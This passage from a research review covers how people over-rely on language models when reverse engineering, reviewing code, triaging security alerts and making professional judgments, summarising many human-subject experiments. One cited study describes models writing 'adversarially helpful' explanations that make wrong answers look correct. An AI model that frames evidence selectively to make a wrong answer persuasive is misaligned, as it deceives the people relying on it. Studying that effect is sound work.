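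Experts who knew the danger were not always careful. E8, an expert, admitted to "relying a bit too much on the LLM support" to go faster, and said this sometimes meant missing important details. This is a rare first-hand report of omissions. Another expert, E9, worried that novices might reverse engineer many programs without understanding them. The novices' scores showed little sign of this, but a test that awards points for naming algorithms might not detect it.

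Experience with models is a different kind of expertise, and it made people more cautious. Participants who often or always used models for reverse engineering sent about 20 queries during the challenge, compared with 35 for less frequent users. Stenberg may have been right to blame inexperience for the time he lost on a false report, but in this experiment, experience with models had no significant relationship with either the understanding rate or the time taken. One possible reason is that people who ask less often get fewer good answers as well as fewer bad ones.

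How people used the model's answers may matter more than how many they asked for. Participants who wrote more names, comments and data types into the decompiled code themselves tended to score higher. Names and comments that came directly from the model showed no such relationship. With the model, the number of these additions per program rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices.

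Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function is a way of understanding it, because the person has to commit to a view of what it does. If the model supplies the name, the person can skip that step. An equally simple explanation is that people who understand a program have more to write down. The researchers also found 154 cases in which a participant read the model's summary and then renamed the function by hand, and people who did this more often had higher understanding rates. Renaming by hand could be a quick way to check the summary, since it is difficult to choose a name without looking at the code.

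The model's names were also less reliable for ordinary functions, where a reader most needed them, than for functions that implemented known algorithms. For the 13 functions that implemented known algorithms, models chose an accurate name 85% of the time and people 66%. For the other 37, models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that was not significant.

In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave 40 people short pieces of decompiled code, some with variable names and types generated by DIRTY, a specialised machine-learning tool. Most were students, and all had some experience of reverse engineering. They preferred the code with the generated names, but the names made no significant difference to how well they answered questions about it. Unlike a chat model, DIRTY can't argue for its choices, so the preference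 must come from the names themselves. Readable code feels easier to understand, and a researcher could easily take that feeling as a sign that the names are correct.

### Asking early

Participants who asked the model about a function early did best. Those who finished asking about a function during their first visit to it averaged 0.13 points per minute, compared with 0.08 for all users of the model, and nine of the top ten worked this way. Anchoring is a reason for researchers to form their own description of a function before seeing the model's, but if it had been a serious problem in this experiment, people who asked early should have done worse than people who waited.

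Basque and colleagues count 11 people in this group in their text and 14 in their figure. The groups in the figure add up to the study's 48 participants, so 14 is probably correct. The advantage is large with either number. They recommend using a model when starting work on a function.

The comparison is correlational, so asking early may have added nothing. First-visit users may have done well because they were skilled or because the functions happened to suit them. Only someone who doesn't understand a function on the first visit needs to return and ask more questions, which takes more minutes and lowers the rate.

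A query made on a "first visit" could also come after the person had read the function. Someone could study a function for ten minutes, form a clear opinion and then ask the model without leaving the function, and the query would still count as first-visit. The most common request in this group was for a summary, which people probably tend to ask for at the start, but the study does not report the order of reading and asking within a visit.

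Even if asking early did help, the summaries could still have anchored participants. Anchoring on the statement that a function performs TEA decryption helps when the statement is true, and many of the points in this experiment depended on statements like that. Early summaries could raise the average score and still narrow the search whenever they contained an error, a pattern like the one in Skitka's flight task. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that randomly varied both the order and the accuracy of the summaries. Basque and colleagues let participants choose the order and didn't plant any errors.

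The order matters more now that agents do much of the reading. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a post from July 2026, one of the study's researchers describes a qualifying round for the DEF CON hacking contest. Partway through opening a program in IDA Pro, he noticed that nobody else in the room had a decompiler open. They were all using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which operated the decompiler for them. The people suggested approaches and discarded proofs of concept that didn't work. According to the post, it is hard to measure how well an expert steers such agents. Participants in the 2024 and 2025 experiment had the code in front of them when they asked for a summary, but a person supervising an agent may read its account of a function without ever opening the function.

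## Whether a model's first account narrows what code reviewers look for

Experiments on code review can test how reading a model's account first affects what a person looks for afterwards. In code review, a developer reads code that someone else wrote and comments on its problems before the team accepts it. Researchers can plant flaws in the code, give some reviewers a model's review before they start, and count the planted flaws each group misses. Basque and colleagues' experiment can't isolate this effect because the reverse engineers chose when to ask the model.

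*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment of this kind. Reviewers who started from a review by GPT-4, which is now several generations old, reported more minor problems but not a greater number of serious ones, and they mostly commented on code the model had already flagged.

### Twenty-nine developers and 48 planted issues

The 29 developers had programmed for an average of 11.4 years, and most had code review experience. They worked on small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, and could run the code and its tests. Tufano and colleagues had planted 48 issues in Java and Python versions of six programs. Most were quality issues, such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match the code below it. About a fifth of the Java issues and a third of the Python ones were functional defects.

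Some reviewers started with no help. Others received ChatGPT's review, attached to the relevant lines of code, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. To simulate a perfect tool in a third condition, the researchers wrote a review that covered every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the reviewers it was automated. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 from each condition.

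| | No review supplied | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
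| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that reviewers kept, on average, 89% of the issues the model raised. (The means in the table give 81%, so the 89% is presumably an average of the percentages for each review.) Many of those issues were real, so this is not an overreliance rate. It may also overstate how readily developers follow a model at work, since keeping a comment in an experimental review has no consequences for the reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations on GitHub, found that projects adopted only 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI agents, a lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions.

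Many of the issues ChatGPT added were trivial. Two developers from outside the experiment rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues found by unaided reviewers 1.8, and the other issues raised by ChatGPT 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious issues. In one program, the code for converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16, and ChatGPT's review didn't include this error.

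### How much the reviewers added

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, yet the people who started from them finished with a median of 50%, the same as people who started from nothing. A simple formula shows how little they seem to have added. Let *c* be the share of flaws on the supplied list, *k* the share of those that the reviewer keeps, and *s* the share of the unlisted flaws that the reviewer finds. Then:

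share found = *ck* + (1 − *c*)*s*

If reviewers kept every planted issue on the list, *s* is (0.50 − 0.42)/0.58, or about 14%. If they kept 89% of them, *s* is about 22%. Both estimates are rough because they mix a mean with a median, but they are far below the 50% that unaided reviewers found.

The list may not explain all of that drop. The issues that GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, in which case unaided reviewers would also have found fewer than half of them. Comparing the two groups on those issues alone would show whether they did, but Tufano and colleagues report only totals. The sample is also small. In their regression, a ChatGPT review barely changed the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them.

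The lines that people commented on are better evidence of narrowing. Individual reviewers covered about as many lines with the model's review as without it, but those who had it tended to cover the same lines as each other. As a group, they covered 23% fewer lines than the unaided group, which covered 484. Some overlap was inevitable because reviewers who kept the same supplied comments had comments in the same places. But if they had also searched as widely as usual, they would have added their own comments to the supplied ones, and together they would have covered at least as many lines as the unaided group. The group with the complete review, which contained no errors, also covered fewer lines than the unaided group.

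A comment is only an indirect sign of attention, because a reviewer may read a line closely and have nothing to say about it. Still, the overlap matters for teams because a second reviewer is useful largely for noticing different things, and that benefit shrinks if both reviewers start from the same list.

Anchoring is one possible cause. Another is effort, since a reviewer who has just checked nine comments may have little patience left for a fresh search. Reviewers with a supplied review spent longer on average, though the difference was not significant, and Tufano and colleagues think reading and checking the comments used up any time saved. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar effect at Meta, where reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written patches, because they felt obliged to check those too. Giving reviewers more time should help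 if effort is the cause, but it would help less against anchoring, because an anchored reviewer doesn't know there is anything left to look for.

In the experiment, years of programming experience had no significant relationship with finding planted issues, but every ten years of experience was associated with about a quarter of a point more confidence on the five-point scale. However, Tufano and colleagues did not test whether the model's review steered experienced people less than others, and all participants had programmed for at least three years.

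### A correct list and a missed flaw

The harm in this experiment was an error of omission, which could occur without anyone believing anything false. Another invented function, which reads a user's medical record from a file, illustrates this.

```c
size_t read_record(user *u, int id, char *out, size_t size) {
    char path[40];
    snprintf(path, sizeof path, "/records/%d.txt", id);
    FILE *f = fopen(path, "r");
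    size_t n = fread(out, 1, size, f);
    out[n] = '\0';
    return n;
}
```

A model reviews the function and lists three flaws:

1. If the file does not exist, `fopen` returns a null pointer and the next line can crash the program.
2. The function never closes the file, so a busy server will eventually be unable to open any more.
3. If the record fills the buffer, the final write lands one byte past the end.

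All three flaws are real. An expert can confirm each in a minute or two, and she may think more highly of the model as a result. But the function also receives a user, `u`, and never checks whether that user may read the record. If no caller checks either, anyone who can choose the `id` can read every patient's file. This is probably the most serious of the four flaws, and it is easy to overlook because the mistake is a missing line and every item on the list directs her to existing code.

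Her knowledge of C helped her check the list, but checking it could not show her what it left out. The overreliance rate would not count her mistake, because every claim on the list was correct. To catch the fourth flaw, she would have to ask what else a function like this should do. She might well have asked that if she had started from the code alone.

### One comment can help

A first account doesn't always narrow what reviewers look for. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether a colleague's comment on one bug would distract reviewers from others. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two pieces of Java code. Both pieces had three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. Half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs.

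In the first piece of code, the comment concerned a parameter that could be null (empty), something reviewers rarely check. Of the developers who saw the comment, 62% found the other such bug, compared with about 12% of those who didn't. In the second piece, the comment concerned a mistake in the program's logic, which reviewers look for anyway, and seeing it made no significant difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from the rest.

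The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. In the first piece of code, 67% of reviewers who saw the comment found the other kind of bug, compared with 82% of those who didn't see it. In the second, the figures were 59% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both are in the direction one would expect if the comment distracted reviewers. With 38 reviewers on one piece of code and 47 on the other, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

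The results are also compatible with those of Tufano and colleagues, because one comment is very different from a full review. A comment that one parameter could be null shows a reviewer what kind of mistake to look for, without suggesting that anyone has checked the rest of the code. A list of nine issues spread over a whole program looks like a complete review. If this explains the different results, a model that mentions one suspicious pattern may help a vulnerability researcher, while its report on a whole file may discourage her from searching it. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

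Reviewers' attention can be uneven even without a model's input, and the order of the files can affect what they find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed the same changes with the files in different positions, and they were more likely to find a bug in a file that came early.

### Numbers and labels

A number can also anchor reviewers' judgments about code without changing what they see in it. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, asked 206 students and 50 professionals to rate how hard a piece of Java was to understand, from 1 to 10. Beforehand, some read that an expert system (actually fictitious) had rated the code 3, others read that it had rated the code 8, and the rest saw no rating.

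On the harder of two pieces of code, students shown an anchor of 3 gave an average rating of 4.67, and those shown an 8 gave 6.22. The ratings therefore differed by about a point and a half, or 31% of the five-point gap between the anchors. Wyrich and colleagues found no sign that professionals were less affected, but the groups were tiny, and only five professionals saw the 3 before the harder code.

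Wyrich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 43 students in which a made-up score beside the code strongly affected the students' ratings of its difficulty but did not affect how well they understood it. This suggests that a model's severity score could pull a vulnerability researcher's own score toward it even if she fully understands the flaw.

A label saying who wrote the code has a different effect. In June 2026, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues published *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 software practitioners reviewed short Python files. People had written all of the code, but for each passage, some participants saw a label attributing it to a fictional AI tool and others saw no label.

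The participants looked at the labelled code for longer. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Many said they had read it more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements, which tends to shrink when people read closely, did not change. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

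This result doesn't conflict with the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues found. The label "An AI wrote this" doesn't describe what the code does or where its flaws are, so it gives reviewers no initial answer to anchor on and no reason to treat any part of the code as already checked. If anything, it gives them a reason to look again.

But the labels in this experiment also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they had used it. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, which is a demanding way to read. Others used it as documentation to help them understand the code. For them the prompt was a first account, and it could mislead them just as the comment above the flaw in XNU could mislead its readers.

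Labels can also affect a choice between two pieces of code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed reviewers two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After reviewers had chosen, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the patches and let them reconsider. Students abandoned their choice 19% of the time when they believed a model had written it, and 6% when they believed a person had. The 14 professionals switched only twice in each condition, but this is weak evidence that experience protects against the bias, because at the students' rate they would have switched only about five times when they believed a model had written their choice.

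A less prominent difference between students and professionals may matter more for expertise. Students mentioned security in 49% of their reasons for choosing a patch, and professionals in 27%. All the reviewers knew before seeing the patches that both would compile and pass the relevant tests. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may therefore have taken correctness for granted and judged the patches on other qualities. If so, the tests narrowed what the experienced reviewers examined. But professionals may simply differ from students in which reasons they write down.

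### Newer models and security flaws

No one appears to have repeated Tufano and colleagues' experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026, or with planted vulnerabilities. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a benchmark paper, still cites it as the evidence that a model's review redirects attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias among reviewers. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) is a protocol for the closest planned study, which will compare people patching vulnerabilities with and without a model but won't test how they search for them.

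In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed 14 developers doing their own work with recent AI tools. Of the biases they identified, fixation led to the most actions that developers later undid. Counting undone actions can detect only mistakes that someone discovers. A developer who builds on a bad suggestion usually discovers it when something breaks, but a reviewer who never looks at a function may not learn of a flaw in it for years.

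Whether the GPT-4 result still applies depends partly on how complete a model's list is. GPT-4's successor, GPT-4 Turbo, did worse on real projects than GPT-4 had on the planted issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo's reviews with 447 comments by human reviewers on the same changes. The model raised only 10% of the points the humans had raised. About 40% of its additional comments were meaningful, so its reviews would have been useful as a supplement, but reviewers who started from them could have missed most of what they would otherwise have raised.

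Newer tools are better, but *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026) found that even the best review agents detect only about a third of known defects. In its results for Gemini Code Assist, Google's review tool, 78% of the tool's comments were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. These results resemble the invented medical-records case on a large scale.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much a reviewer's search can narrow before she finds fewer flaws than she would alone. Suppose she would find half the flaws alone and keeps everything correct on a list that contains a third of them. To match her unaided result, she must find at least a quarter of the rest. By the rough estimate above, Tufano and colleagues' reviewers found between 14% and 22% of the issues missing from their lists. The break-even point falls as lists become more complete. In the complete-review condition, the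 list included every planted issue, so searching further made no difference to the score.

Applying any of this to vulnerability research requires caution. The largest program in the experiment had 528 lines, most of the planted issues were not functional defects, and the reviewers were ordinary developers. A security specialist habitually asks what an attacker controls, which these developers may not have done. That habit might lead her to the missing permission check whether or not it is on the list. But a real codebase may be thousands of times larger, so she has to rely on something to decide where to look.

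The harm from a narrowed search also depends on the reviewer's job. A bug hunter who needs one good flaw loses little if a model leads her to it, but an auditor who has to declare a product safe needs to find every flaw, and the company that will ship the product needs her to as well.

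## Whether explanations help security analysts reject wrong advice

When a model judges that a function is safe or an alert is harmless, it usually gives reasons. Many people who build and regulate such tools expect these reasons to help analysts catch mistakes, because analysts can check them against the evidence and reject the verdict if they don't match. But fluent reasons might instead persuade analysts to follow the model more often, whether it is right or wrong.

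Few of the relevant experiments involve vulnerability research. Several concern the work of security analysts, who monitor an organisation's systems and decide which alerts indicate attacks. Analysts read less code than vulnerability researchers and usually have less time for each decision, but a researcher sorting through a long list of findings makes similar decisions.

### Checking and persuading

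Suppose a model supports its wrong claim about `store` by correctly citing the length check in `first_caller`. An expert might notice that the explanation covers only one caller, or the correct detail might convince her that the model's analysis of the code is reliable.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked models to explain wrong answers. The models often reframed the question or picked out details that favoured the wrong answer, and their explanations made it look correct to both people and other models. Agreement among the human raters was low, so the evidence is weaker for people than for models.

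An explanation is more likely to help when checking it is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people answered reading comprehension questions with an AI's help. Working through the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's decision instead of doing either.

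If this carries over to code, explanations should help more when a model reports a flaw than when it rules one out. An expert can read one function to check the claim that `second_caller` passes an unchecked length. To check that `store` is safe, she still has to find every caller, so the explanation saves her little work.

To tell whether explanations help analysts check advice or just persuade them to accept it, an experiment must include both right and wrong advice, each with and without explanations. The figures below are invented.

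| | Verdict alone | With reasons that expose errors | With reasons that persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow right advice | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| People follow wrong advice | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 74% | 83% | 80% |

Accuracy rises with both kinds of explanation. Reasons that merely persuade can raise it because most of the advice they lead people to accept is correct. What distinguishes the two is how often people follow wrong advice, which measures of trust and overall agreement don't reveal either. If *r* is again the share of verdicts the model gets right, then:

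change in accuracy = *r* × (change in following right advice) − (1 − *r*) × (change in following wrong advice)

If explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by six points when the model is right 80% of the time. Accuracy would fall by almost nine points on findings like those from xclow3n's mature SAML library, where one in 18 was worth reporting.

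### Security tasks without professional analysts

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave security tasks to two exploratory focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in the field. The tasks resembled those in CompTIA Security+, a certification exam covering basic professional skills. Eleven students worked unaided and ten could use any language model.

The group with models did better on routine tasks. The largest gap was on a legitimate email that looked suspicious enough to mislead most of the unaided students: only 18% of them judged it correctly, compared with 88% of those with a model. (Ten people can't produce a figure of 88%, but seven out of eight can, so two of them probably didn't answer.)

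On the hard tasks, students with models were better at matching some defences to attacks. But they often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems ready) against exploits of previously unknown flaws, where it offers little protection, and several of them missed the correct answer to another hard question. Pekaric and colleagues suspect that fluent output led students to accept wrong advice. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report what the models advised, and students sometimes chose not to consult one, so some of the mistakes may have been their own.

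The groups also differed in the range of their ideas. When students were asked how to prevent phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), 70% of answers from the group with models recommended training, compared with 27% from the unaided group. The students with models gave broader and better organised answers, but some sound suggestions, such as logging in by fingerprint, came only from unaided students. The code reviewers who started from ChatGPT's list overlapped in a similar way.

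Pekaric and colleagues conclude that psychologically resilient people make better use of models. Among the ten students who had a model, resilience correlated strongly with accuracy (0.86). But the standard deviation of their resilience scores was only 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the correlation depends on differences of a point or two. The questionnaire covered how well people recover from stress, not their skill in security.

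Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, came closer to measuring overreliance because they counted how often people changed their minds. In one task, 34 people from varied backgrounds sorted phishing emails from legitimate ones with help from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. In the other, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity looked for intrusions in tables of network measurements with help from GPT-4. A few people did both tasks. None of the 24 was a professional analyst or had hands-on experience of intrusion detection.

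Participants caught 75% of the intrusions with GPT-4 and 59% when they worked alone. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Counts of how often participants did or didn't change their minds are more informative.

| | Phishing emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong and accepted correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Started wrong and ignored correct advice | 8 | 6 |
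| Started right and adopted wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

People who started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice about a third of the time (8 of 22 cases for emails and 6 of 20 for network traffic). Tariq and colleagues do not give an overreliance rate, but their other figures allow an estimate. GPT-4 was wrong in 13% of the 48 network traffic sessions, or six. In five of those, someone who had been right seems to have adopted the model's wrong answer.

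For emails, about 12 of the model's 138 responses were wrong, and only three people switched from right to wrong. The two rates are not strictly comparable because participants could ask several questions about one email, but the difference is large. One reason may be that most people can check a claim about a suspicious link, while few can check one about connection counts. GPT-4 may also have been more convincing than Llama. Six wrong answers are far too few to choose between these explanations.

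The experiment can't isolate the effect of the models' reasons, because almost every answer gave some. In the phishing task, 98% of the responses pointed to specific parts of the email. The responses varied more in tone. About half were definite, as in "This is a phishing email", and the rest hedged. In a regression, the odds that participants followed an answer were almost five times as high for definite answers as for hedged ones (coefficient 1.57, *p* = 0.026).

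Tariq and colleagues take this to mean that confident wording leads people to accept advice, even when it is wrong. But obvious cases could produce the same pattern, because a model is likely to sound more confident about a crude scam, which people would have recognised anyway. A cleaner test would give participants the same answer in confident and hedged wording.

These results apply most directly to a capable person working outside her field. A vulnerability researcher who knows C but has never read Bluetooth firmware may be in a similar position. The results are much weaker evidence about an analyst who has looked at network traffic every day for ten years.

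### What working analysts report

Professionals describe themselves as cautious. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks on an organisation. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026, with people from 17 organisations. Seven were analysts, and the others were engineers, managers or people who test defences by attacking them.

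The interviewees valued models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but most rejected them for central decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. When they imagined delegating more to models, they worried more about attacks going unnoticed than about false alarms, the usual complaint in these teams. The interviewers had asked them to assess five listed risks, including overreliance, so it is hard to know how much of this worry they would have expressed unprompted.

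*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar attitudes in 892 unprompted Reddit posts about using language models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters mostly described models as an aid to their own decisions and rarely gave them full control. They reported gains in efficiency but complained about unreliable output and the work of verifying it. All but 29 of the posts came from a single forum, and Nath and colleagues could not verify that the posters did the jobs they claimed.

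The interviews and posts are good evidence that cautious attitudes are common in the profession, but they can't show whether a cautious analyst rejects a wrong answer during a shift. Distrust did little to protect the students in Skitka's flight task. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees were also very willing to adopt models and felt that competition left them little choice. An analyst who distrusts a model but has to clear more alerts because of it may not have time to act on her distrust.

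*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Rheault, 2026) reviews research on AI in investigations and calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" safeguard. The only directly relevant evidence in the review is a study in which ten expert reviewers judged deceptive reports about cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. The sample is small, and judging whether a report is genuine differs from judging a model's advice about an alert. But the study measured experts' behaviour, and they did worse than the professionals' accounts of themselves would suggest.

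### More reasons, more trust

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) varied how much explanation came with a model's advice. They showed 34 participants nine real changes to a Python project. For some changes, participants saw only the model's recommendation to accept or reject. For others, they also saw its review comments, and for the rest they saw the comments plus short explanations beside the lines that had mattered most.

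Participants trusted the fullest version most, rating it 3.99 out of 5, but agreed most often with the middle version, at 89%. The bare recommendation had the lowest trust and the lowest agreement. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra explanations led people to question the model more. If so, people could have been checking better or doubting needlessly, depending on whether the recommendations they questioned were wrong. The researchers measured agreement, not whether people rejected wrong advice. People also didn't take significantly longer with the fullest version, as they might have if they had checked more carefully.

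Participants' stated reasons were a poor guide to their behaviour here too. When they saw a recommendation without an explanation, they often did what the AI recommended, but none of them cited agreement with it as a reason for a decision.

### The 228 evaluators

A field experiment outside security comes much closer to the design in the table of invented figures. It took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage*). They worked without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, or with a recommendation and GPT-4's reasons. They made 3,002 decisions, and a panel of four human experts set the standard for which were right.

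GPT-4's advice strongly influenced evaluators whether or not it included reasons. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), an account by a technology company, evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, compared with 54% when they received no advice.

The reasons mattered most when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports from the newest version of the research that the reasons made evaluators especially likely to reject a proposal and "substantially" increased false negatives, meaning proposals that evaluators rejected but the panel would have advanced. Okoone adds that false positives, weak proposals that evaluators let through, became less common. Neither account gives the error rates. Overall, recommendations without reasons brought decisions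 closer to the panel's, but recommendations with reasons did not. The researchers attribute this to people being less likely to check the proposal themselves and overrule a mistaken recommendation after reading a persuasive text.

In an earlier version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the results were more favourable to AI, and evaluators made better decisions with either form of advice than alone. It is therefore unsettled whether advice with reasons was better than no advice. In both versions, however, people followed advice more often when it came with reasons, but their decisions were no better than with a bare recommendation.

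A vulnerability researcher makes a similar choice when a model recommends dismissing a finding. If she wrongly dismisses a real vulnerability, she is unlikely to notice, whereas investigating a false finding usually reveals the mistake. If the model's persuasive reasons mainly lead researchers to dismiss more findings, any resulting mistakes will be the kind that is hardest to discover.

The experiment also gives some support to the idea that reasons help when people can check them. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective criteria, such as whether it met a factual requirement, giving reasons made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the model. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. In the mouse-tracking data, people who clicked more while considering an objective rejection were more likely to overrule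 it, especially if they had seen reasons, though they may have clicked more because they already disagreed. Most claims about code, such as "the callers validate `n`", can be checked in principle, which should make them more like the objective criteria. A claim such as "an attacker is unlikely to bother with this" is closer to an opinion.

Expertise did not seem to reduce the influence of GPT-4's reasons. Lane and colleagues found the same effects among 72 experts as among 156 community screeners. But their experts were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, who might know the programme well but have no background in health care. MIT Solve reports that AI assistance helped novice reviewers most. Both findings could be true if the advice swayed experts just as much as novices but experts had less to gain from it.

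The comparison with vulnerability research is limited because the evaluators were screening proposals quickly, and the standard they had to match was itself a matter of opinion. They also had no test that could settle a disagreement with GPT-4, whereas a vulnerability researcher can sometimes run the code and see whether it crashes.

### How far the pattern holds

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment with a similar outcome. People relied on an AI's predictions somewhat more when a language model explained them, but their decisions were about as accurate as with the predictions alone. Taken at face value, this means the additional agreements were wrong about as often as they were right. If the AI was right more than half the time, explanations that simply made people agree more often, whether or not the AI was right, would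 have made their decisions more accurate. The changes were small, though, and chance could account for the difference.

The most striking figures are less certain than when they first appeared. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it explained itself in fluent prose and 37.5% when it showed only its estimated probability of being right. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026, they reported that the differences between their four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), and in the new abstract they conclude that no single kind works best everywhere.

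The revision doesn't show that explanations are harmless, because a real effect could easily produce a result like that. But the explanations were compared with a probability, and a stated confidence of 55% gives the reader a good reason to check. Part of the gap may come from that warning rather than from any harm done by the explanations.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether explanations help vulnerability researchers reject wrong advice, though the materials would be fairly simple. Experts would review a model's right and wrong verdicts on findings that someone had already confirmed or refuted, seeing half the verdicts with reasons and half without. The models would also have to be recent, since GPT-4 gave the advice in several of these experiments, and current models make fewer mistakes and may give better reasons for the ones they still make.

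Experts could do better in such a test than the 228 evaluators did. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

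## Whether expertise has protected doctors, judges and other professionals

Researchers have tested doctors and judges against bad advice far more often than they have tested vulnerability researchers. People tend to cite the results as proof that expertise protects or that it doesn't, which runs together three different claims:

- Experts are immune, so wrong advice doesn't make them any less accurate.
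- Experts are less affected, so wrong advice costs them some accuracy but costs novices more.
- Experts are affected equally, so wrong advice costs both groups the same.

A study of experts alone can refute immunity, but it can't choose between the other two claims.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. Their conclusion means that experts are not immune, but expertise could still offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how research on the bias began in aviation and later moved to medicine. Some of the best evidence on the effect of experience now comes from radiology.

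### Radiologists and wrong ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), compared how 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

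| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong rating. But they did much better than the others, which supports the claim that experts are less affected. Moderate experience made little difference.

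The figures also allow rough estimates of underreliance and overreliance. A radiologist who misjudged a mammogram when the AI was right had rejected good advice, so underreliance was about 20%, 19% and 18%, from the least to the most experienced group. Overreliance was at most 80%, 75% and 55%, because some radiologists could have rejected the AI's wrong rating and then chosen another wrong one. The most experienced group resisted more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, whereas general distrust of the AI would have led them to reject more of both.

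Even so, their overall results were modest. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, so a radiologist who copied every rating would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did as well as that. Weighting the percentages in the table by the 28 correct and 12 incorrect ratings gives them an accuracy of about 71%, compared with 64% for the moderately experienced and 62% for the inexperienced.

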